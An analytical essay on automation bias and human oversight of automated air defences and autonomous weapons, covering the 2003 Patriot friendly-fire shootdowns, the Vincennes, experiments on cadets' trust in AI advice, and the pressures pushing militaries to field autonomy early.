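Some of the Army's confidence dated from the 1991 Gulf War and was poorly founded. Early in that war, a Patriot battery appeared to make the first wartime interception of a ballistic missile, but according to Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day*, it was a false alarm and the crew had fired two interceptors at nothing. Hawley writes that the Army did not act on anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. CSET found that by 2002 official guidance had made automatic mode the default, the opposite of the Army's original advice.

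After 1991, as the Army relied more on the software, it reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley thinks it had accepted the common myth that more automation means less need for skill. He argues that the reverse is often true. Operators who supervise software have to know it well enough to recognise its rare mistakes, but they have few chances to learn what those look like and don't get the regular practice of operators who fire every missile themselves.

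Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked researchers in 2004 how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of supervision and can't reasonably be expected to do it reliably. But the software of the time was not dependable enough to run unsupervised. He calls this situation the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, a phrase he borrowed from the design researcher Donald Norman.

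Poor training made the problem worse. Crews practised set drills until they qualified for duty, which the Army's own board criticised as rote learning at the expense of critical thinking. Patriot had to operate under what officials call "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone sit at the controls. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whichever mode it is in.

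Hawley says a senior technical specialist on the investigating team later read his 1992 paper and told him it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself thinks researchers can predict only what kinds of error a design will produce, not when or how often they will occur.

The Army afterwards added oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the software's classifications. By 2017, however, training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

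On 10 December 2004, the day Central Command released its findings on White's death, the Army announced that its own investigation had found Patriot successful (*10 December 2004 Military News*, 2004). That was a fair description of its performance against ballistic missiles. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused any damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as certain successes and one as probable. But Patriot was there to stop missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, and it was responsible for both shootdowns.

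### Four false alarms and nine missiles

Friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the 30-day campaign, a ratio it gives as 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even if software almost always identifies friendly aircraft correctly, a large share of its alarms can still be false.

Suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties and never misses a real missile. Then:

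- False alarms: 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1
- Real alarms: 9
- Share of alarms that are false: 4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) = 31%

The software would correctly identify 99.99% of friendly sorties, yet almost a third of the objects it labelled as missiles would be friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only the 99.99% figure would trust an alarm far too much.

The error rate in this example is invented. The example also treats each sortie as a single chance of error and assumes that every aircraft passed within view of a Patriot. There were about 60 Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At one error per 10,000 observations, two million observations would produce 200 false alarms. Errors also aren't random, because an aircraft with a failed transponder, such as the Tornado, is at risk from every battery it passes.

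The number of real missiles is also debatable. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites Central Command as saying that Patriot crews chose not to engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. If those count as real alarms, the share of false alarms falls to 21%. The actual record was similar, as Patriot engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its targets were friendly. That figure leaves out any false alarms that crews recognised in time.

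The odds were worse for the Tornado's crew than the overall figures suggest. Central Command's list of Iraqi launches contains ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missiles. If the list is complete, every alarm for an anti-radiation missile was false, including the one that led to the Tornado crew's deaths. The Patriot crew could not have known that in the minute they had. But the people who wrote the rules could have asked how likely such an attack was before allowing crews to fire based on a symbol and a silent transponder. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Coyle, a former Pentagon weapons tester, said crews needed much more restrictive rules if they couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane.

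The same calculation supports the opposite conclusion against an enemy that fires many more missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles that month, the four false alarms would have been fewer than one in 200 alarms, and a crew that stopped to question each alarm would have let real missiles through. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. Hawley agrees, and warns that operators who trust the automation too little in a mass attack could be overwhelmed.

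### The airliner and the cruiser

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people.

The Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis. According to CSET, Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew were under extreme stress. They were fighting Iranian vessels and had warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

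In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use the Vincennes to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. They write that the crew "rejected this output" and substituted their own wrong judgement. But they cite CSET's paper for this claim, and Kahn co-wrote that paper, so the two accounts amount to one source.

The accounts also differ on whether the crew rejected the correct information or, as CSET's paper has it, failed to recognise it. Sailors who overlooked or misread a correct display would need a clearer display or better training under stress, whereas sailors who saw the right answer and disbelieved it would need a reason to trust the machine more. The best evidence on this would be the ship's recorded data and the crew's testimony to the Navy's investigators, but neither account quotes either.

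It is also unclear in what sense Aegis "identified" the airliner. By CSET's own description, sailors can assign an identity to a track by hand or switch on a function that does it automatically. If the Vincennes crew were doing it by hand, Aegis gave them data such as the aircraft's speed, course and transponder reply, and they had to work out whether it was civilian.

The case supports a narrower claim than algorithm aversion: the ship apparently had correct data, but this did not prevent the attack.

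Crews are sometimes right to overrule a machine. Coco recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an early-warning system's report of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not respond. A rule that crews should always trust the machine would have been disastrous in his case, but always trusting their own judgment would not have saved Flight 655.

### Similar weapons, different crews

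Patriot and Aegis have comparable modes, but CSET finds that the Army leaned towards trusting the machine and the Navy towards trusting the sailor.

On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The crew can also use automatic functions separately. For example, they can have the software query transponders within a certain area without letting it label tracks as hostile. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

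A Navy training manual from 1991 warns sailors that their IFF equipment may well be faulty. If a contact doesn't reply, they should get as many aircraft as possible to investigate. That is better advice than telling crews to trust the system. But the manual also tells sailors to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A Navy crew who followed that advice with only a minute to decide might have fired at the Tornado too. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster and is weak evidence of how the Navy trained people before it.

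The accidents can't show which approach is safer. The Army killed three people in two mistakes and the Navy killed nearly 300 in one, but the difference in deaths comes from which aircraft happened to be flying past. A fair comparison would require knowing how many tracks each service had handled correctly in similar conditions.

Some accidents with air defences may have nothing to do with trust in software. In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during a training exercise. Early press reports mentioned both a mechanical jam and a computer fault as possible causes, and writers have since cited the accident as an early killing by a robot. A jam would be a failure of maintenance or mechanical design, so the case is relevant here only if there is good evidence that the software was at fault.

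The same caution applies to a more recent shootdown, which may not have involved misplaced trust in automation. Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg had shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both aircrew ejected safely. The Gettysburg is an Aegis ship, but Central Command's statement described only "an apparent case of friendly fire". A crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft because they trusted bad data or because they misread good data, and the statement doesn't indicate either.

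### Could anyone have prevented them?

Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if everyone working in it is careful. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned, and tight coupling means that each failure leads to the next so quickly that people have little time to step in.

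White's death is a good example of this. Commanders put the launchers on standby to prevent another accident. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so this safeguard created a new way to fire by mistake: an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to shoot. The launch came seconds after the misunderstanding.

The reply to Perrow is that some organisations do complex and dangerous work with very few disasters. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study management, call them "high-reliability organizations". Hawley's examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People in these organisations stay wary when things are going well and catch small errors before they grow. Hawley accepts both arguments. He thinks Army Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

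Much of what went wrong in 2003 supports the reply, because people had foreseen it. The IFF system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had made sure it was properly fixed. A working transponder alone would have saved the Tornado, and the RAF's inquiry recommended ordinary remedies, such as checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning that works for every kind of failure.

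But Patriot crews would find it hard to copy the practices of a carrier's flight deck. Deck crews launch and recover aircraft constantly, so they see many small errors and learn from them. A Patriot crew may watch a screen for months without a real missile appearing. Simulators help, but Hawley points out that extreme situations are the hardest to train for, and those are when a crew most needs to know that the software is wrong.

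## Do soldiers and officers trust machines too much?

The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust their system, so the shootdowns of 2003 can't show how readily soldiers trust machines when they haven't been taught to. Experiments can test this more directly, and in the most relevant one so far, West Point cadets followed a computer's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. But the cadets were identifying pictures of aircraft in a survey, and even before any computer advised them, they were much better at it than the civilians.

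### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The cadets' task came from an earlier experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten real rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

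In each round, participants first gave their own answer. Most of the time, they then saw advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it agreed with a person's first answer about half the time, leaving no reason to change it in those rounds. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed.

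Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to reject its advice, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They expected the middle group to over-rely on AI because of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, and combined the scores into one index. When the adviser was an AI, people at the bottom of the index changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with roughly average scores and fell to 16% at the top.

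The curve has the predicted shape, but it shows how often people switched their answers, not how often they were wrong to switch. The people who knew most about AI switched even less than those who knew least, so on this measure alone they could appear the most averse to AI. The results for participants who had done badly during practice are better evidence that the most knowledgeable people were well calibrated. Among those with the least AI background, only about half of the switches prompted by an AI replaced a wrong answer with a right one, which is no better than chance, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

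The top of the curve also rests on few people, because only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The researchers compared people who already differed in what they knew, and didn't test the effect of teaching them about AI. The results are a reason to worry that a short introduction to AI could make soldiers rely on it more before they get better at judging it, but don't show that this would happen.

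### Cadets against civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the results as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
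|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to the paper's summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to its text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Same, when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Same, when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
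| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two sets of switching rates differ by a factor of about two, probably because they are calculated from different totals, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the text, civilians switched 12.1% of the time with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. Their overall rate should fall between those figures, but the summary table gives 23%, which is their sum. This would happen if each rate in the text were a share of all rounds with advice, including the half that used the other adviser. The cadets' figures fit this explanation less exactly. Either way, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians.

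The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested as when told testing was still under way, while this description made almost no difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human hardly mattered to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, and in real life it would be sensible to trust a well-tested system more. In the experiment, however, advice from the "extensively" tested adviser was just as likely to be wrong, and ten rounds were too few for the cadets to discover this. Claims about testing influenced their trust, so it is important that such claims are true.

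The rates for wrong advice come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The raw figures of 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often participants followed wrong advice, because their denominators include rounds in which the AI was right. In a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. The cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

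### The missing rejections

Both groups appear to have rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. The figures don't seem to support the paper's conclusion that people were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that West Point's training had done nothing about this. If the conclusion were supported, it would be an important warning about algorithm aversion.

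The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, or 1,180 in total. Four of the experiment's nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 of these rounds should have had AI advice. The paper's total is close to that, at 516, which suggests that it includes every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

The AI's advice should have been right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and the paper counts 229 of these as rejections. A cadet could reject right advice only if their first answer was wrong, so for all 229 rejections to be real, first answers would have had to be wrong in at least 89% of those rounds. They were wrong only 23% of the time. Most of the "rejections" were therefore probably cadets who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

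A proper measure of excessive scepticism would count only the rounds in which the person started out wrong and the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. Until they or others publish the narrower count, the experiment provides little evidence on whether cadets are too sceptical.

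### Better calibrated, or better at spotting aircraft?

The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what they would have got by guessing, since there were only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, but a cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a good reason to reject it, whatever he thinks of AI.

In the nine-country experiment, people who got every practice round right switched their answers on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got every round wrong. Differences in skill could therefore explain part of the gap between cadets and civilians.

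After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI, the cadets still made fewer mistakes. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. Someone who guesses every time has an almost one in five chance of getting at least four right. Some civilians with high scores were probably lucky, so adjusting for scores would not have removed the whole effect of skill.

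It is also unclear whether the cadets' education in AI made the difference. They knew more about AI than the civilians did, but in the statistical model neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The difference may instead come from how West Point selects its students, how it trains them to make decisions, or how many of them tried hard. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't identify the cause. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to a course on AI and give everyone the same task before and after it.

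The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, and came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on the year, which is true, but opinions of AI may have changed since then. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Horowitz, a co-author and former Pentagon official, said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

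There are two reasons to think real crews would rely on a machine more than the cadets did. In the nine-country experiment, people switched their answers three or four percentage points more often in harder rounds, and combat is harder than any survey. The experiment also made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice, then reminded them of that answer, whereas a Patriot operator saw the software's classification first and had no earlier judgement to defend.

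The experiment also couldn't measure errors of *omission*, in which a crew does nothing because the machine raises no alarm, since participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. A drone could slip past a battery, for example, because the software missed it and nobody was looking at the sky. Following wrong advice is an error of *commission*, as when a crew fires at a friendly aircraft because the software misidentifies it as a missile.

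### What officers say they trust

Officers' opinions are easier to study than their behaviour. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, asked each officer to imagine a large war against an equal opponent and rate nine hypothetical AI systems. A computer randomly combined each system's features, such as its purpose, its precision, how much humans controlled it and how many civilians it killed. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature raises or lowers trust on average.

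Precision made a large difference to officers' trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.62 for the next level and 0.59 for the lowest. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) or protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They trusted it less when it was fully autonomous. International regulation increased their trust.

On average, these officers leaned towards trust but were selective about it. Even the 0.59 for the least precise systems is above the midpoint of the scale, and equals about 3.4 out of 5 on the original questionnaire. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's earlier essay on the survey for the Modern War Institute, presents the officers as sceptical of working with AI, but the averages suggest a milder attitude.

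One officer wrote that for strikes with no accountable human, "I want to see precision above 95% accuracy". How strict this standard is depends on what the 95% measures. If 95% of the objects the weapon attacks are valid targets, one attack in 20 hits something else. If the software correctly classifies 95% of friendly aircraft, it would have produced about 2,050 false alarms across the 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 campaign. An officer who sets a high standard can still misjudge how much to rely on a weapon that meets it.

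In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission. This is compatible with the West Point results, because Lushenko compared cadets with senior officers, while Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians. Lushenko's results suggest that young officers may accept more mistakes in exchange for military success than their future commanders would.

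The West Point results also show that surveys of this kind can be a poor guide to behaviour. Cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as civilians, even though they scored slightly higher on general trust in AI, at 0.61 against 0.59. They also found AI more exciting and saw more uses for it, but they worried more about its dangers and were less likely to think it more accurate than people.

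There is little evidence from other armed forces. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (*Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, 2025) surveyed cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy and noted that data on how algorithms in combat affect military personnel remain limited.

### Watching the pilot instead of asking

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to measure pilots' trust in flight. Its Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed software for dogfighting, put sensors in the cockpit of a small training jet to record pilots' physical reactions. The pilot being studied sat in the back and worked on other tasks while the software appeared to fly the jet. In the early flights DARPA described in 2021, a safety pilot in the front seat was actually flying it, following the software's instructions.

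A pilot who keeps glancing outside to check the manoeuvre is relying on the software less than one who keeps working, even if their questionnaire answers suggest otherwise. A racing pulse, though, could reflect distrust, excitement or the physical strain of a tight turn. And a pilot who stops checking has trusted the software too much only if it makes mistakes that the pilot could have caught. To test whether pilots' trust matches the software's reliability, researchers would have to make the software fail in some flights and not others, and see whether pilots checked more when it was less reliable.

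### Why people check good machines less

A 2016 review of automation research by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So improving a machine can make its user worse at catching its mistakes.

Operators stop checking reliable systems for mostly practical reasons. Checking takes time and effort, and an operator whose checks never find anything soon learns that they aren't worth it. Like the Patriot crews, she also gets little practice at recognising mistakes. The review compared systems with constant accuracy to systems whose accuracy varied, so steady accuracy may matter as well as high accuracy, since occasional periods of poor accuracy remind people to check.

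More automation bias doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes overall. Suppose one system is right 80% of the time and its operator catches 70% of its errors, while another is right 99% of the time and its operator catches only 10%. (These figures are invented.) Then:

- Errors that get through with the first system: 20% × 30% = 6%
- Errors that get through with the second: 1% × 90% = 0.9%

The second operator is far more complacent, but her system is still much safer, so an army would be wrong to choose the first system to keep its operators alert.

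But the second system becomes the worse of the two if its accuracy drops to 80% because the enemy starts jamming it or it moves to a crowded harbour. If its operator still catches only 10% of errors, she will miss an error in 18% of all cases, three times the rate with the first system. Her habits were reasonable for the old conditions, and the screen may not show that conditions have changed.

People may also take more risks once they feel protected. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, a War on the Rocks commentary by two serving officers and a researcher, calls this behavioural adaptation and gives examples from driving. Drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the vehicle in front, and some Tesla drivers fell asleep with Autopilot on. The commentary acknowledges that later research found a less clear link between safety measures and risk-taking than the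 first studies had. Drivers are also an imperfect comparison for soldiers, who have supervisors and usually can't choose when to switch the automation on.

### What helps

According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs for reducing excessive trust encourage users to question the machine's output and verify it independently. An air defence console could ask the operator to classify a track before it shows the software's answer, or show the aircraft's speed, height and transponder reply separately from the label "missile". These checks take time, so they suit decisions that allow several minutes better than those that allow only seconds.

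Having the machine explain its answers is less reliable. The same review found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. A simple explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and a busy operator may not read a complicated explanation.

Good training can't fully make up for a bad interface. CSET studied accidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft and found that interfaces contributed to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends that manufacturers keep the design consistent when they upgrade a system and clearly tell existing users about any change. A pilot who has used one kind of control for ten years will expect the next version to behave the same way.

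The evidence that training helps is promising but indirect. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, but only a trial that randomly assigned the training could confirm it. The War on the Rocks commentary recommends teaching operators about their own tendency to over-trust as well as the machine's limits, and cites road safety research in which this kind of awareness reduced bad outcomes. It also suggests monitoring operators' performance as well as the software's, much as some cars use a camera to check that the driver is watching the road.

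The commentary's other proposal is to introduce AI in stages. Its example is the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which planned to use machine learning first to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software, and then in systems that adapt during a mission. One of the three authors was about to become the wing's vice commander, so the praise for its plan isn't independent. The idea is still sensible, because operators see the software's mistakes while the consequences are small. But the commentary doesn't test whether soldiers who start this way are later better at judging how much to trust AI.

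### What a test of individuals leaves out

The experiments all study one person at a time, but people above the crew made many of the decisions behind Patriot's failures. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of institutional over-trust could cause accidents even if no individual operator showed automation bias.

Boeing's 737 Max is a civilian example of misplaced trust in software. The War on the Rocks commentary recounts how Boeing added flight-control software so that it could sell the aircraft as an update to an older model, which spared airlines a lot of pilot training. On two flights, a faulty sensor caused the software to push the aircraft into repeated dives. The pilots fought the software, but everyone on board both aircraft died. Testing the pilots for automation bias would not have revealed the problem, because it was Boeing that had trusted the software too much, and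 the regulator had trusted Boeing.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve these technologies even when they distrust them, and calls this a serious problem. They might approve a system because their superiors want it, because the alternative looks worse, or because they think someone else has checked it. If they also tell their crews that the system has been "extensively" tested, the West Point results suggest that the crews will rely on it more.

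Kahn and colleagues propose studying this with experiments on teams. Researchers could give two groups of crews the same software, tell one group to follow it by default and the other to confirm each track with a second source, and then introduce the same errors for both. The results would show how much a procedure changes what crews do, but not why an army adopts one procedure over another or buys the software before anyone has run the test.

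## What pushes armed forces to field these weapons early?

An army may field a weapon that it knows needs more testing because it fears that a rival will field one first, or because enemy jamming keeps cutting the link between its drones and their pilots. It may also have more drones than people to fly them, or have spent so much on a programme that nobody wants to stop it. These pressures all have some basis in fact, but they usually justify less autonomy than people claim. In 2026 the US government issued orders with deadlines based on several of these pressures.

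### The fear of coming second

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that technological superiority doesn't automatically make a country safer. When militaries hurry to field complex technologies they only partly understand, each becomes more likely to lose control of one, and an accident in one country can harm others.

An example with invented numbers shows why careful governments might field a weapon early anyway. Two rival countries are each developing an autonomous weapon, and each can finish testing it or field it early. A country that fields early loses 2 points to accidents. If only one country fields early, it also gains 1 point from its advantage and the other loses 4, because falling behind hurts more than being ahead helps. If both field early, the advantages cancel out and each country just loses the 2 points to accidents.

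| What a country does | Its result if the rival finishes testing | Its result if the rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes testing | 0 | −4 |
| Fields early | −1 | −2 |

Both countries do best if both finish testing, and neither gains by breaking ranks. But neither can be sure what the other will do. If *p* is the chance that the rival fields early, then on average:

- Finishing testing gives −4*p*
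- Fielding early gives −1 × (1 − *p*) − 2*p*, which is −1 − *p*

Fielding early is the better choice once *p*, the chance that the rival cuts corners, is above one in three. A government that puts that chance at 40% should therefore cut corners too, even though it thinks the rival probably won't. If the rival finds out, it has a stronger reason to field its own weapons early.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense, and that an unsafe weapon does not help its owner. His point about spending is weaker now, at least for the United States. The Trump administration wants $53.6 billion to expand drone production in 2027, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. But much of that could go on drones with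 little autonomy, and US spending alone would not make an arms race.

His point about safety changes the example. The 4-point loss depends on the rival's untested weapon working. If it breaks down often or attacks the rival's own troops, a country without one might lose only 1 point. Finishing the tests would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. But a government can't test its rival's weapon, and may assume the worst, that it works. Scharre himself worried that competition could lead militaries to cut testing short.

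### How hasty are China and Russia?

American officials describe their rivals as careless. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, claims without offering evidence that competitors use AI and autonomous technologies with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a different reason for speed in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum of 29 June. He wrote that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year. That is a good reason to worry about American factories, but most such drones need a pilot, so the figure is weak evidence of how far anyone trusts autonomous ones.

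The evidence on Russia is better. Its late-model V2U drones probably choose their own targets, and nobody can call them back, which suggests that Russia accepts a high risk to civilians. Outsiders don't know what tests it ran before using them, however. Russia's Grom combat aircraft has progressed slowly, so it has not rushed every weapon.

Without test records or a captured weapon like the V2U, there is little evidence that China is fielding autonomous weapons recklessly. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes a Chinese strategy of disrupting American decision networks with cyber attacks, electronic attacks and long-range strikes. That strategy would make the United States want weapons that can work without a link to headquarters, but it doesn't show how thoroughly China tests its own.

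But governments act on their estimates, and an unsupported claim can still push an estimate above one in three. Trump's June memorandum also orders intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including how other countries govern it. The information could correct the estimate in either direction, provided officials are willing to accept evidence that a rival is more careful than they thought.

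### When the link fails or time runs out

A remotely piloted weapon depends on a radio link that an enemy can cut. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a weapon that can act alone continues its mission while others become useless. ARI adds that nobody can recall a weapon after its link fails, so mistakes are hardest to stop when autonomy is most useful.

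Jamming is a better reason to let a weapon finish an attack on its own than to let it choose the target, and it doesn't justify putting autonomous targeting in every drone. Ukraine's pilots already pick the target and leave only the final approach to software. A drone needs to select its own target only if the link fails before anyone has found one, which is most likely far behind the front or when the target is moving. Even then, a commander can send the drone to a fixed target or accept that it will be wasted.

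Speed is a stronger argument, but mainly for defence. If 60 attack drones fly towards a base at 50 metres a second and its radar detects them 6 km away, the defenders have two minutes. An operator who takes ten seconds to approve each shot can approve 12 in that time, so the base needs five operators or an automatic mode. Against 600 drones it would need 50 operators, and an automatic mode becomes hard to avoid. The operator of a drone hunting supply trucks often has minutes to spare, and if she takes too long, a truck gets away but nobody on her side dies in the next few seconds.

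Advocates of military AI also claim more broadly that the side that observes, decides and acts faster will win. CSIS argues that the American staff system is too slow and that AI can cut some decisions from days to minutes. That argument is about headquarters rather than weapons, and if software saves two days of planning, an army still has the ten seconds a person needs to approve a strike.

### More drones than crews

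Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of expensive, sophisticated weapons and large numbers of cheap autonomous drones, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

Large drone attacks take a lot of people. In Ukraine, a strike with one small first-person-view (FPV) drone takes three to six people, so launching 200 at once would take 600 to 1,200. Autonomy is attractive because it could let an army add drones without adding crews at the same rate.

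Software that finds and attacks targets could replace a drone's pilot and the person watching its sensors, but someone would still have to prepare the explosive, launch the drone and decide whether to attack in that area at all. An army could also save much of the pilot's time by automating only the flight to the area. The pilot could then fly several drones in turn, taking over each one as it arrived and choosing its target.

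The number of drones per operator may also gradually increase. An operator with three drones can study each video before she approves an attack, but she can't do that with thirty, even if the rules still require her to approve every attack. The unit would then be relying on the software for nearly everything, without anyone having decided to trust it more.

Low prices can also make the harm from mistakes easier to overlook. A $6,000 drone that succeeds 80% of the time might fail by crashing into an empty field or by hitting the wrong vehicle. An army can make up for the crashes by buying more drones, but if the drones are hitting the wrong vehicles, buying more multiplies the harm.

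### Sellers and sunk budgets

ARI argues that a weapons programme gains supporters once procurement begins, that units come to depend on weapons in the field, and that doctrine adapts to the equipment available. Suppose a company builds drone factories in three congressional districts, and an Army brigade gives up half its artillery to make room for the drones. A test then shows that the drones often confuse tractors with tanks. The money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, but cancelling the drones would leave the brigade short of firepower. The people in charge therefore have a strong reason to keep the drones in service while they look for a software fix. Acting on the test result would have been much easier before the brigade gave up its artillery.

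Sellers can also influence what a military thinks it lacks. On 30 September Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that will identify gaps in the military's capabilities and propose solutions. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, the study's leaders are SpaceX founder Elon Musk, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, and its report is due on 28 January 2027. Luckey probably knows better than most officials what autonomous weapons can do, but Anduril sells them, so he has an obvious interest in which gaps the study identifies. The project will also hear from policymakers and national security experts, which may help offset that interest.

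Companies sometimes push to keep limits in place. ARI describes a 2026 contract dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted to keep safety guardrails on its software and the Pentagon refused to accept them.

### "Speed wins"

In the Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

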